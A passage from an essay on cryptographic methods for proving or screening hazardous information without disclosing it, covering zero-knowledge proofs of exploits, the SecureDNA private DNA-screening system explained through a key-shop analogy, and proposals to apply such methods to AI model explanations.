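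Blockchains may suit the method better. They run programs that hold money, and anyone who sees how to exploit such a program can take the money first. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes proofs that a secret series of transactions would, for instance, empty an account. These proofs make public only short fingerprints of the records before and after the transactions. Someone who finds an exploit could use such a proof to claim a reward without first handing over the exploit.

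### Checking orders against a hidden list

Screening software has a different problem with secrecy, because it must compare orders with a list of hazards. Suppose a shop cuts keys to order, and local hospitals don't want it to copy their master keys. If they give the shop a list of the patterns, a burglar who gets the list can make the keys. If the shop instead sends every order to whoever keeps the list, that person could make a key to every customer's home.

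Hashing the patterns doesn't solve this. A key with five cuts, each of ten possible depths, has only 100,000 patterns, so anyone could hash them all and read both the list and the orders. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how their system, SecureDNA, uses a third party called a keyserver, which holds a secret number. In the key shop, it would work like this:

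1. With the keyserver's help, the hospitals scramble each pattern on their list using the secret number. The database stores only the scrambled patterns.
2. The shop disguises a customer's pattern with a random number of its own and sends it to the keyserver.
3. The keyserver scrambles the disguised pattern with the secret number and returns it.
4. The shop removes its disguise, which leaves the customer's pattern scrambled by the secret number alone, and sends this to the database.
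5. The database replies that it has a match or that it doesn't. If it does, the shop refuses to cut the key unless the customer has authorisation.

An example with small numbers shows why the shop can remove its disguise. Suppose the pattern is 5, the keyserver's secret is 7, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The shop picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5^3, which is 10. The keyserver returns the remainder of 10^7, which is 14. Raising to the power 15 undoes raising to the power 3 in this arithmetic, so the shop calculates the remainder of 14^15, which is 17. That is also the remainder of 5^7, so it matches the database's entry for pattern 5. The keyserver received only 10, and the database received only 17. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards from them.

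A dishonest shop could still submit every pattern and note which ones match. The keyserver prevents this by limiting requests to about the number of orders a shop could really make. At 50 a day, trying all 100,000 patterns would take five and a half years.

SecureDNA cuts each DNA order into short overlapping pieces and checks each one against a list of hazardous pieces. The list also includes predicted variants of some of them and leaves out any piece that occurs in harmless sequences. The designers split the system's secret number among several keyservers, so an intruder has to break into more than one to obtain it.

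The DNA screening system is much closer to everyday use than Cheesecloth. Baum and colleagues, who offer it free, tested it on 67 million letters of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. They report that it is fast and cheap and very seldom flags harmless DNA. However, they were evaluating a system they had built themselves, and real orders are a poor test of how many hazardous sequences it would miss, because hardly anyone orders them.

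The database still learns how long an order is, perhaps whether it shares pieces with another customer's order, and which hidden entries it matches. A customer whose order the company refuses can guess that something in it is on the list. A company can also ignore the answer and make the DNA anyway, which Baum and colleagues say software alone cannot prevent.

The hidden list also makes the defence harder to check. The database signs a dated record of which version of the list it used, so a company can prove that it screened an order. But an honest scientist whose order was refused can't look up the entry to argue that it is wrong. Baum and colleagues suggest that governments could one day screen for new threats without publicly acknowledging them. That would help keep a dangerous discovery secret, but it would also make mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

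### Applying these methods to a model's explanations

Using either method on the explanations that a model gives its users is still only a proposal. Anthropic's ledger is the closest of these cases, because its hashes cover software flaws that Claude models found. Cuéllar and colleagues proved the existence of flaws that people had already found and published, and Baum and colleagues screened DNA orders.

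Hashes would be the easiest to adapt. A developer could publish a hash of a model's full reasoning trace along with a cautious final answer, and show the trace to an auditor once users had installed a fix. The auditor could confirm that nobody had edited the trace since the hash was published. That would help hold the developer to account, but it would not help the hospital technician, who needs the details on the day she finds the malware.

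A zero-knowledge proof could help a little sooner, by letting an AI agent that found a flaw in the hospital's software prove to the technician that the flaw exists without telling her how to exploit it. She could then take the software offline. But the method needs a claim that a computer can check exactly, such as "this program writes outside its memory", so it wouldn't work for a prediction like "the attacker will probably look for the backups next".

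Private matching has a similar limit, because it compares exact pieces. It could work for DNA sequences that a model designs, but a model can word the same dangerous explanation in thousands of ways, and a list can't contain them all. The technician might find it more useful for checking her own files. A security company could let her compare them with a hidden list of malware fragments without uploading patient records, and attackers could not read the list to see which of their programs it had missed.
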